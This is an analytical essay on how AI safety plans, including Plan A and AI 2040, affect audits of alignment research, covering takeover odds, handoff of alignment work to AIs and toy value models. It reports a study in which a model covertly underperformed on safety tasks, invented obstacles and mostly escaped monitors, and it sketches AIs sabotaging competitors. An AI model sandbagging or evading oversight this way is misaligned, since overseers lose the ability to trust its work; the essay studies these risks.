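| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly |
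| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AIs quickly, perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Get research out of AIs with limited computing power and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

The same step can produce a different gap under each plan. The toy plan's last step was to establish whether AIs are trustworthy enough to take over. Under Plan C, an auditor would look for tests that a company could finish within weeks. Under Plan D, a small team would also have to be able to run them. Under Plan A, the auditor could ask for a theory of what makes an AI trustworthy, since researchers would have years to develop and check one.

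Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. An auditor who follows this advice will mostly report gaps in methods that need little time and few resources.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed version of Plan A. It is a year-by-year story about how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and they recommend it as the least bad plan they know of. It comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that had previously published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wants the transition to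 take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

In the story, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their AI chips, and each country's inspectors check the other's chips. New training runs stop for about a year while the two sides fit each other's data centres with devices that can detect training. Companies can still run their existing models.

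Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to make it safe. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, a policy called total research transparency. Firms in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Governments make progress reversible by ensuring they can destroy new data centres if the deal collapses. AI matches the best human experts in every field in 2035, and governments hold it at that level until 2040.

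*AI 2040* also sketches what might happen if the United States chose differently in 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports estimates from a comparison by Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2040*'s six authors. The takeover column gives Lifland's own estimates, which assume that governments or companies try each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors.

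| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China verify a joint slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
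| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

There is also a Plan S, in which governments stop frontier development indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect a shutdown to break down eventually.

These are rough guesses, and there are other estimates. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the Project's executive director, gives odds of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". In the interview, Kokotajlo says he does not expect the world to solve alignment in time. On either set of figures, the authors think the plan they recommend is unlikely to happen.

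They also disagree about how bad the alternatives are. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. An auditor who trusts the lower estimate could reasonably concentrate on making Plan C work a little better, while one who trusts the higher estimate would have more reason to look for research that makes a different plan possible.

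### Research that only a slowdown would require

Plan A creates research problems that Plan C does not. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing, kits that restrict existing data centres to running finished models, and tools for inspecting them without exposing customers' data. A company working alone with a few months' lead would need none of these.

Total research transparency also raises the problem of how to find a model's hidden flaws without its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that outsiders can audit a model's training code and data far more easily than its weights. One reader preferred the weights, because researchers have many more techniques that need only those. The reader worried mainly about models that cheat to earn reward. AI companies presumably search their training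 data for the causes of cheating, and their models still cheat. A co-author then acknowledged that most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AIs could fully inspect. An auditor working from Plan A should therefore ask who is developing ways to find hidden problems from code and partial data.

The authors acknowledge another gap in how to handle AI persuasion. They propose taxing it heavily but aren't happy with the idea, and one of them lists finding a better version among their top recommendations for future work.

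An auditor could still take the wrong list from *AI 2040*. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the roadmap published with *AI 2040* is written for Plan C, so its steps fit a lead of months, while the main story allows a decade.

### Scoring research across several plans

Instead of choosing one plan, an auditor can weight each plan by its probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of plan *i* and *v*ᵢ(*r*) is the value of agenda *r* under that plan, then the expected value of the agenda is

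*V*(*r*) = the sum of *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*r*) over every plan *i*.

The probabilities and values in the following example are invented, although the probabilities fall within the authors' ranges if C and C+ count as one plan. The slow agenda needs years to produce anything, and the quick one produces a modest improvement within months.

| | A | B | C | D | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | |
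| Value of the slow agenda | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Value of the quick agenda | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 |

The slow agenda scores 0.10 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75, and the quick one scores 0.30 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.05. The slow agenda is the better investment even though it has a 75% chance of being worthless. An audit under Plan C alone would score the slow agenda 0 and the quick one 2.

The result is sensitive to both the probabilities and the values. If the probabilities were 0.03, 0.08, 0.39 and 0.50, which also fit the authors' ranges, the slow agenda would score 0.70 and the quick one 1.28. With the original probabilities, the slow agenda would fall just behind the quick one, at 1.00, if it were worth nothing under Plan B. An auditor who scores research this way should publish the probabilities and values so that a funder can see which of them decides the ranking.

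Giving the quick agenda no value under Plan A is also unrealistic, because companies in *AI 2040* rely on control methods for years while their models approach the level of top experts. If the quick agenda were worth 2 under Plans A and B, its score would rise from 1.05 to 1.55, close to the slow agenda's 1.75.

A defender of Greenblatt's advice could object more strongly that Plan A provides so much time and money that today's research would hardly matter. According to Hamamoto, Lifland's comparison allows for a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A but only 200 under Plan D. Twenty people working for a year now would add 10% to the total under Plan D and 0.002% under Plan A. If researchers could do the slow work just as well after a deal, a value of 10 is much too high. That value makes sense only if the work has to start early, for example because each result depends on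 the previous one and extra people can't speed it up.

The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed, but some research could change them. A president might be more willing to propose a deal if engineers had already shown that inspectors could verify it. If such work moved two percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.02 × (0.72 − 0.25), or about 0.9 percentage points, on Lifland's estimates. An audit that treats the political probabilities as fixed would miss this benefit of verification research.

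### Planning without governments

Marius Hobbhahn's January 2025 short-timeline plan belongs near the bottom of Greenblatt's table because it assumes that no developer will be willing to stop racing. A government could force unwilling developers to stop, but that would require a different plan.

Leaving governments out can be a sensible precaution, because measures that companies can take alone should still be available if governments help. A plan that needs a treaty is useless without one. But this reasoning only supports the measures on the list, which may omit research that would be valuable if governments did act.

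Hobbhahn has since welcomed a plan that depends on them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Hobbhahn's response to *AI 2040*. Hobbhahn first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available. He hopes for much more work of this kind, especially from people determined to build AGI.

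Events since January 2025 have tested the assumption that governments will stay out. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January 2027.

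These commitments don't give any company more time before its rivals catch up, so Hobbhahn's assumption about racing has held up better than a general assumption that governments will do nothing. But they do change the list of gaps, because somebody now has to work out what an outside auditor should measure and how to tell whether a company's controls would stop a model that was trying to evade them. Someone now needs the results of that research by a deadline, which was not the case in early 2025.

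The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind about the order of events. In *AI 2040* the international deal comes before serious regulation at home. Less than a month after publishing it, the team suggested that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first. Hamamoto lists the team's four options, and each one depends on something that regulators would have to measure:

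- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Regulators would need to detect secret improvements.
- Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for openly published safety work (perhaps 25%). They would need a definition of safety work that companies couldn't stretch.
- A limit on which models may automate AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. They would need to establish which model did a piece of work.
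- A maximum level of risk, with independent assessors to enforce it. The assessors would need a reliable way to estimate risk.

An auditor who copied the steps of *AI 2040* in July would have ranked the international versions of these problems above the domestic ones. By August, its own authors had reason to reverse that order.

None of the plans covers a US government that takes over the AI companies for domestic reasons and has no wish to fight or bargain with China. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the team had overlooked a government takeover, which seemed an obvious possibility because the government has legal powers it might use, the companies are unpopular, and candidates competing over AI might favour the simplest promise. The team only partly overlooked it, since Plan B merges the major American companies' projects into one that the president ultimately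 controls, though it combines this with sabotage of China. Research after a domestic takeover might be secret, so an auditor would have to ask which agendas could continue without outside critics.

### Separating hopes from forecasts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve *AI 2040* before publication, objected that it mixes hopes with forecasts. In Mowshowitz's summary of the criticism, readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included to make the story realistic. For example, Ngo would prefer a slower handoff to AIs than the one in the story, and Mowshowitz thinks the authors would too.

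An auditor needs to distinguish events that the authors want, which are steps that may need research, from events they merely expect, which are part of the background. This can be hard, as lie detectors show. The story describes them at length, but when a reader asked how much depended on them, the AI Futures Project replied that they only illustrate how new technology might change society, and that the case for Plan A doesn't rest on them. Yet when another reader asked about secret AI projects, one of the authors named lie detectors among the technologies that would make everyone confident by 2040 that none existed. The author added that inspectors would probably find a large secret project without them. An auditor could therefore defend either listing lie detectors as a gap or leaving them out.

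*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* partly concedes Ngo's point. It expresses regret that the two kinds of statement weren't separated more clearly, and refers readers to a supplement on the plan's assumptions. An auditor should start from that supplement instead of the story.

Krier, who works at an AI company, argued more broadly that detailed scenarios fix some assumptions in advance, so readers end up thinking within the paths on offer. He prefers government strategies that keep many options open. His objection resembles the complaint about plan-based audits, and the experiments with fault trees give it some support.

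The *AI 2040* team replies that it is hard to write a coherent scenario in favour of a chosen outcome. While drafting the plan, they often found that an idea they liked conflicted with another part of it, and had to choose between the two. They urge Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to try the same exercise. Their reply is a good defence of writing plans, because a vague strategy would have hidden those conflicts. But it doesn't answer Krier's point about readers, who may find it even harder to think outside a coherent story.

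### If the deal collapses

The researcher Tom Davidson worried about what Mowshowitz calls the "dry tinder" problem. If a deal slows AI research but companies keep building data centres, computing power accumulates. If the deal then collapses, developers could race much faster than they could have before it. Kokotajlo accepts that they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

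The proposed deal is meant to be reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy or seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. Each side might also hold a switch that disables the other's machines. If this worked and the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly where they stood before it. One participant in the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that leaders would accept an arrangement that lets their greatest rival cripple their economy.

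Plan A doesn't guarantee a ten-year lead time, because the deal could collapse. Suppose the deal has a constant chance *h* of ending each year. The chance that it lasts ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰, which is about 60% if *h* is 5% and about 35% if *h* is 10%. A slow agenda that produces results only in the tenth year would be worth about 6 or 3.5 under Plan A instead of 10. In the earlier example, its expected value would fall from 1.75 to about 1.35 or 1.10, which is still slightly more than the quick agenda's 1.05.

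We can't estimate *h* clearly from history. Hamamoto reports the precedents that worry Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote parts of *AI 2040*. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The auditor should therefore add a branch for a deal that collapses after a few years. Even if both sides destroyed the new data centres, developers would be back in a race with little time. They would need quick methods that might have to work on models more capable than today's. The auditor should also favour slow agendas that produce useful results along the way.

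Another response is to make a restart slower. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan proposed destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines those factories need. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but feared that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a greater advantage if everyone else had given up their chips. Whether an auditor should ask for research that fits into months or into decades depends on which of them is right.

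### Making people more intelligent

Some readers wanted to use the extra time to make people more intelligent, which *AI 2040* hardly considers. This isn't alignment research, but its supporters hope that more capable people would do alignment research better or find safer alternatives to building superintelligence. One commenter asked why it was missing even from Plan S, arguing that alignment might be far harder than the authors believe and that a more intelligent population would have options nobody can think of now.

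Replying for the AI Futures Project, one author said the world could become better prepared in other ways, such as improving public debate or requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe. The author added that enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence, and do it faster. A large rise in the whole population's intelligence would also take at least 40 years, according to the reply, since most people would probably wait to see how the first enhanced children turned out. The commenter answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop such a race.

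People who work on enhancement were divided about the methods. One had earlier promoted gene editing in adults, but now considered that proposal far too optimistic without major breakthroughs. This person found changing the genes that children inherit more promising, and thought it was quite likely to work within about 20 years. On that estimate, enhancement doesn't belong in a ten-month plan but could reasonably appear in one that lasts several decades.

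The author also left the topic out because it would "raise a lot of hackles", though they would have included it if they had thought it important. This reason emerged only because a reader asked. A plan written to persuade politicians may omit an unpopular idea partly because of how it would look, and an auditor who copies the plan's steps will not know that.

Plans by people with other priorities would help fill such gaps. Lifland hopes *AI 2040* will lead others to propose alternatives, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a minimum standard for judging rival proposals. The former advocate of adult gene editing is starting an organisation that will spend its first year on a roadmap for enhancing adults' intelligence, covering the possible methods, their limits and the problems that others could work on separately.

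## What happens to research that matters after AIs take over alignment work?

Most published plans use whatever lead time they assume to reach the handoff, when AIs take over alignment work. Greenblatt and Larsen's 2026 alignment roadmap, written for a responsible company with a lead of a few months, describes the steps to the handoff in detail. An auditor who works from those steps will ask who is helping people reach the handoff safely. No step covers research that becomes important only afterwards, even though the plan fails if the AIs fail after the handoff.

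Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap "a very rough draft representing in progress thinking" and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes. They think that even if a company follows their advice, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has so little time and money to spend on safety.

### From preparation to handoff

The preparation phase has already begun. It lasts until AIs more than triple the effective labour going into a company's AI research, or can do almost everything a fairly senior research engineer did there in early 2025. Until then, the AIs are too weak to threaten human survival directly or to transform safety research.

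Both of these change in the second phase, mitigation and elicitation. A scheming AI could now do serious damage, so the company has to limit what such an AI could achieve. The company also has to get good safety research out of its AIs, which Greenblatt and Larsen call elicitation. Some of the AIs' work goes into buying time, for example by designing better ways to verify an international agreement.

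The company then pauses general capability improvements once its AIs reach "Min-H", the minimum capability level for a handoff. An AI at this level has enough general ability for a handoff if it is also aligned well enough. It must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work once people have improved its alignment and some narrow skills. A scheming AI could reach Min-H, since the threshold measures only capability. Larsen guesses, with little confidence, that AIs at Min-H would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times.

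During the pause, the company uses most of its remaining lead to make the AIs trustworthy. It saves the rest because the AIs will also need time after the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that real companies will be this deliberate. They expect companies to make AIs too capable too quickly, without ever deciding to hand off, until people are too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

In the last phase, people inside the leading project "will no longer need an overall strategy". The AIs build and align their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways in which the AIs might prevent a misaligned superintelligence:

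- They find a cheap way to align far more capable systems and give it to competitors, which leads to a world with many aligned AIs.
- They stay ahead of every competitor, because safe methods remain too expensive for competitors to adopt.
- They get governments to bar competitors from building AI, or to make everyone use the expensive methods.
- They sabotage competitors, for example by hacking them, or the leading company takes over the world.

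These futures would require very different research. The first needs cheap alignment methods, while the third depends on whether regulators can tell who is using expensive ones. The roadmap lists no research for any of them because it leaves that work to the AIs.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt explains why he thinks handing alignment work to AIs could succeed. He hopes the first AIs in charge will start in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects. The first AIs would then not need to be perfect, because each generation would correct some of the remaining faults.

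A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *e*ₙ be the size of a fault in generation *n*, and suppose that each generation multiplies it by *r*:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *e*ₙ.

Each generation multiplies a fault by a factor *r*, which is below 1 inside the basin and above 1 outside it. After 20 generations, a 1% fault shrinks to about 0.01% if *r* is 0.8 and grows to about 38% if *r* is 1.2. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know exactly how it works or how hard it is to get into.

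### Bowman, Clymer and AISI

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, divided *The Checklist* (2024) into three chapters: preparation, a period in which AIs do much of the safety research, and life with broadly superhuman AI. The last chapter has no checklist items. Bowman hoped not to need any, because AIs would be better than people at whatever safety research remained, and people would be unlikely to recover from a major error made that late. This was his own view, not a commitment by Anthropic.

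Bowman's list nevertheless goes further than the roadmap. He wants a complete solution by the end of the second chapter, either to aligning substantially superhuman AI or to a related problem such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction from people). He expects automated researchers to do most of this work while people keep understanding enough to judge the results. An auditor using *The Checklist* could therefore match research on aligning much more capable systems to an item on the list, but might classify it as work for AIs.

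Josh Clymer says his goal is to put himself out of a job. He wants people to "pass the buck" to AIs, and he thinks human researchers should aim for this rather than try to align superintelligence directly. A developer has passed the buck when AIs do most of its internal software research and human oversight no longer has much effect on safety. This could happen even while people still click a button to approve each new model.

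Clymer would hand alignment work over to AIs only if they were more trustworthy than the people they replaced and more capable at everything relevant to the task. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to check. The task could be to create a safe superintelligence, or only to build a more capable successor that takes the next step. A developer could also ask an AI adviser whether to trust it with either task.

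AISI is planning partly for the period after the handoff. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team chooses honesty as its first goal partly because it thinks even a superintelligent system would probably have to be honest to be safe. The guarantees it seeks might hold for systems far above human level. But AISI also expects AIs to do much of the later research. An honest AI could study the rest of alignment without sabotaging it, and the team plans to sketch safety cases for using AIs this way.

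### What drops out of the audit

The largest omission is research on aligning much more capable successors. The roadmap's tests are for AIs near the level needed for a handoff. Those AIs must then align systems that no person could test in the same way, perhaps many times over. In the toy plan, an auditor would be satisfied if enough people were working on *s*₃, the question of whether the first AIs are trustworthy enough to take over alignment work. The auditor's report would be the same even if nobody were studying whether *r* is above or below 1.

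Some of this research is possible now. For example, researchers could give a model a small known fault, let it help train its successor, and repeat this for several generations to see whether the fault shrinks.

An auditor would also miss research on which values the successor AIs should have. Greenblatt wants the AIs to remain corrigible to a group of people or a human-run institution. People would still decide how to govern Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe. This postpones the hardest questions about values, but someone has to choose the group and decide how its members can change their minds.

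*AI 2040* goes a little further and sketches rules against slavery and torture for settlers in space. One reader pointed out that such rules raise philosophical problems, such as what counts as a bad experience. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that advanced AIs might be able to solve nearly all of these problems. They conceded that AIs might not become good enough at philosophy by default, and that making them so could be very difficult. They wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

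Someone in the same discussion also asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion forever. One participant replied that few people would want this, and that beliefs would still change over long periods. The questioner thought that one person could start the practice and others would copy it to prove their loyalty. If the questioner is right, people might make permanent choices soon after the handoff, before the AIs had finished the philosophy.

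The third omission is how to judge research that people cannot check. Plans cover this only while people are in charge. The roadmap proposes tests whose answers people can hold back, such as asking an AI to rediscover unpublished work on alignment theory. Another possible test is to give an AI only the knowledge available in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. After the handoff, AIs will assess research by other AIs without anyone having the answers.

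One problem on the AISI team's list would matter both before and after the handoff. When an AI designs a computer system, it can usually choose among a huge number of designs that meet the request. A misaligned AI could pick one with a weakness that it can exploit later, and a reviewer who checked only whether the design worked would approve it. The team wants a method, which it calls unexploitable search, for choosing among good solutions in a way that prevents this. An auditor who asks only who is checking AI-written research for errors could overlook the problem, because the design might not contain an error.

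### Why planners leave the later work to AIs

Clymer gives the main reason for stopping at the handoff. If AIs have only six months to develop a safe superintelligence but work ten times as fast as people, they can do five years' worth of research. They can also experiment on the systems they are trying to align, while people today have to guess what those systems will be like. He accepts that some people should work directly on superintelligence in case progress is extremely fast, but he doesn't expect it to be.

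There is also a reason to work on the earlier problem first. Suppose that *h* is the chance of a good handoff and *a* is the chance that the AIs do well after a good handoff. The plan then succeeds with probability

*P* = *h* × *a*.

If *h* is 50% and *a* is 90%, adding one percentage point to *h* raises the chance of success by 0.9 points, while adding one to *a* raises it by 0.5. If *a* is only 30%, adding a point to *a* helps more. The defence is therefore strong if AIs will probably do well after a good start. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts that chance at over 90%, with a question mark, even with a lead of only about a month.

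One of Greenblatt's estimates makes Clymer's five years look optimistic. Greenblatt assumes that if AIs multiply the labour in AI research by *x*, they multiply the speed of safety research by about *x*⁰·⁶, because safety research is more confusing and harder to check. A tenfold increase in labour would then speed up safety research only about fourfold, making six months equivalent to two years. This estimate is for a period before the handoff, when people still have to supervise the AIs, so the speedup could be larger afterwards. But the AIs' successors may also gain capabilities faster than anyone can work out how to align them.

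Greenblatt describes this risk in terms of a "tax", the effort needed to stay in the basin compared with the effort needed to build more capable AI. Staying in the basin might take negligible effort, or it might take ten times as much as the capability research, in which case a developer that did the work would fall behind unless its AIs could slow everyone else down.

Richard Ngo suggests another reason for doubt, which is that large numbers of capable researchers don't always make progress. Psychology has attracted many intelligent people who passed difficult exams, but in his view their work over the past few decades hasn't much improved our understanding of the mind. Ngo offers this as a guess about why AI has changed the world less than its test scores would lead us to expect. If he is right, multiplying the number of AI researchers by their speed will overestimate what they can achieve.

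A defender can answer that keeping people in charge would not solve the problem. One reader who reconstructed Greenblatt's argument supposed that a rival was three months from a catastrophe and that preventing it required 25 to 125 years of conceptual work, so the company would have to speed up that work 100 to 500 times. The reader guessed that AIs could do this if left alone, but that the speedup might be only tenfold if people insisted on checking everything. The reader admitted that these numbers had no firm basis. If a tenfold speedup were enough, the company could keep people in charge.

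### Research that looks right

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks the most likely cause of disaster is "slop", meaning work that looks good but is wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes his scenario, in which a laboratory asks its AI, which need not be scheming, how to align superintelligence and gets a plausible answer that doesn't work. The laboratory adopts the answer and lets its AI improve itself faster. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

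One reply is that developers will also test their AIs on problems whose answers they can check. An AI that solves old puzzles in physics and makes surprising predictions that come true is clearly capable of more than slop. This is a reasonable test of ability, but an AI could pass it and still give bad answers about alignment. AISI's team warns of a similar difficulty in its own experiments. Tasks that people can easily oversee may also be unusually easy to align, so success on them could hide ways the method fails elsewhere.

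Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asks how an AI could learn to give alignment advice that its trainers can't recognise as good. In his example, set in 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy wants an AI that will tell it if its forecast of AGI around 2050 has no good basis. But the judges it appoints always award prizes to whoever reassures them that the danger is even smaller than they thought, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them too.

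Clymer proposes training AIs to improve their opinions the way careful people do, rather than to copy the opinions those people hold now. A trainer would give the AI new evidence and check whether it changed its view as sensibly as the most reasonable people would. If it did, and wasn't hiding misaligned goals, it should reach conclusions about as good as those people would reach after years of thought. For illustration, he imagines an AI that can do three months of a person's thinking creating one that can do six months, and so on up to decades.

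A critic objected that several three-month thinkers can't always replace one six-month thinker, because some ideas have to be developed in sequence by a single mind, and said that the organisation Ought had tried something similar and failed. Clymer accepted that his example was probably an inefficient way to make AIs safe. He expects the first AIs to gain most of their ability by training on tasks with known answers, then to get some training on tasks that are harder to judge.

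So the disagreement is still about whether good judgement carries over from one sort of task to the other, as Yudkowsky said. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* acknowledges that grading research might be only slightly easier than producing it. This matters a great deal because, according to the same essay, many AI companies' main plan is to automate safety research.

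Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. AIs could do a huge amount of it, and the results could help people automate conceptual research safely. He thinks this has a real chance of success but finds failure "unfortunately plausible". For instance, AIs might sabotage the work, or companies might not give it enough time and computing power.

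Carlsmith's distinction is useful to an auditor because a line labelled only "automated alignment research" could look well covered if a hundred people were automating experiments and nobody was studying how AIs reason about questions without clear answers. The roadmap does include the second kind of work. Greenblatt and Larsen want to improve AIs' reasoning on such questions, though they worry that this would also make AIs more capable in other ways. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski thinks the danger of slop gives capability and alignment researchers a common interest. An auditor who excludes anything that improves capabilities would miss this work.

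Nate Soares of MIRI worries about people as well as AIs. He calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that its main plan would work. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that people who work on alignment with AIs will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks it is probably impossible to reach superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to that answer. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to stop. Even with better AI researchers, a company could receive the right advice and ignore it.

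### How well AIs do research now

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI looked at research tasks that staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote code for running models for users.

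The rapid rise is evidence that AIs will soon do much more research, but weaker evidence that they can take over alignment work. OpenAI measured AI research in general, and the 46% covers only tasks that somebody had already chosen and that would take a person up to half a working day. A handoff requires AIs to choose the problems themselves and to notice when a whole line of research is mistaken.

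OpenAI had published a more worrying result for the defence two weeks earlier, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Its output didn't disclose the worse performance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

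The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the problem doesn't affect every capable model.

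Wentworth's scenario is about AIs that try to help but produce bad research by mistake. Astra, by contrast, was evidently able to do better, since it did so when OpenAI described the work differently. OpenAI could measure the difference because the tasks had graded items, which makes them the kind Carlsmith considers easiest to automate. A question such as how to align a superintelligence would have no score to compare. A company that judged Astra by its capabilities research would have expected about 60% more from its safety research than it got.

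### Questions that affect the handoff itself

Even if AIs will do most of the later research better than people, people may need some of the answers before they can decide whether to hand alignment work off to them. One commenter discussing *AI 2040* on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested leaving later questions to wiser future people, except where the answers inform decisions that people must make now. An auditor can apply this test by asking whether a different answer would change whether, when or how people hand off the work.

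| Later question | How the answer could change the handoff |
|---|---|
| Do faults shrink or grow from one generation of AIs to the next? | If they grow, people should not let AIs build their own successors |
| How much time will the AIs need? | The company must stop its own preparations early enough to leave that time |
| Who may instruct the AIs, and how can people change this later? | A bad choice may be impossible to reverse |
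| Can the AIs do good philosophical work? | If not, people should delay the handoff or keep the decisions that depend on it |
| What exactly counts as torturing a digital mind? | Probably not at all, if people can still decide later |

The question about time has the most direct effect. With a six-month lead, a company can spend five months preparing if its AIs need one month after the handoff, but only two if they need four. Greenblatt expects that companies will have to guess how long their AIs need, so even a rough estimate beforehand would be valuable.

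If the answers are bad, the company also needs an alternative to handing off. Greenblatt and Larsen consider letting competitors overtake it while it puts all its resources into safety research it can share with them. They also consider copying human brains into computers, so that human minds could work at the speed of AIs. They guess this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs and an enormous budget, and consider it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months. An alternative that takes years is useful only if someone starts on it long before the company finds out it can't hand off, so an auditor should check for such work now.

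Ngo wants a slower handoff, which is relevant to who may instruct the AIs. In *AI 2040*, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo, who was a paid consultant on the scenario, argues that most people could not understand and consent to such a change so quickly, even if experts were confident about it. He also thinks the citizens of each country should be able to decide how much influence AI has there. This would require research on how people without technical training could judge the evidence for a handoff, and there is little reason to include such research in a plan for one company.

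A slower handoff would also make the line between earlier and later work less clear. Greenblatt allows that people might trust AIs with some tasks before others, so AIs might take over experiments while people stayed in charge of strategy. An auditor could then give each task its own handoff date, and the research needed to supervise strategy would stay on the list longer. But Greenblatt and Larsen think letting responsibility drift gradually to AIs would probably be riskier than one planned handoff.

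Soares's objection implies that the company must also decide what evidence would make it cancel the handoff, and no AI can settle that for it. If its leaders wait to decide until they have used up most of their lead over rivals, they will have strong reasons to explain away bad news. They could instead commit in advance, for example, to stopping if an AI does worse work when the task concerns safety. Researchers would then have to work out which results should count and how to get them from an AI that may be trying to hide them.

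## Why does foundational research appear unneeded in a plan-based audit?

A plan-based auditor treats the steps of a safety plan as fixed and gives a research agenda credit for helping with one of them. Foundational research may be most useful when it changes the steps. A new concept can add a step that nobody knew was necessary, or remove one that many people were working on. The auditor gives the agenda no credit until such a change happens.

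Debate is an example of a safety method that grew out of foundational research. In the 1980s, theorists of computation studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate by analogy with this theory. An auditor with a safety plan in 1990 would have found no step that required interactive proofs, yet AISI's whole debate sketch draws on them. The example slightly overstates the case for theory because it was chosen in hindsight. Most of the theory of the 1980s has done nothing for AI safety, and interactive proofs were developed without alignment funding.

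Interpretability has a possible example of a concept that removes a step. Many researchers came to believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so a network must be untangled before people can study it, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its original evidence. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, an auditor who reported that untangling was well covered was measuring progress on a step that researchers could have skipped.

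The value of such research depends on how much better the new plan would be. If the current plan succeeds with probability *P*, a better plan would succeed with probability *P*′, and the research has a chance *q* of leading to the better plan, then the research is worth

*q* × (*P*′ − *P*).

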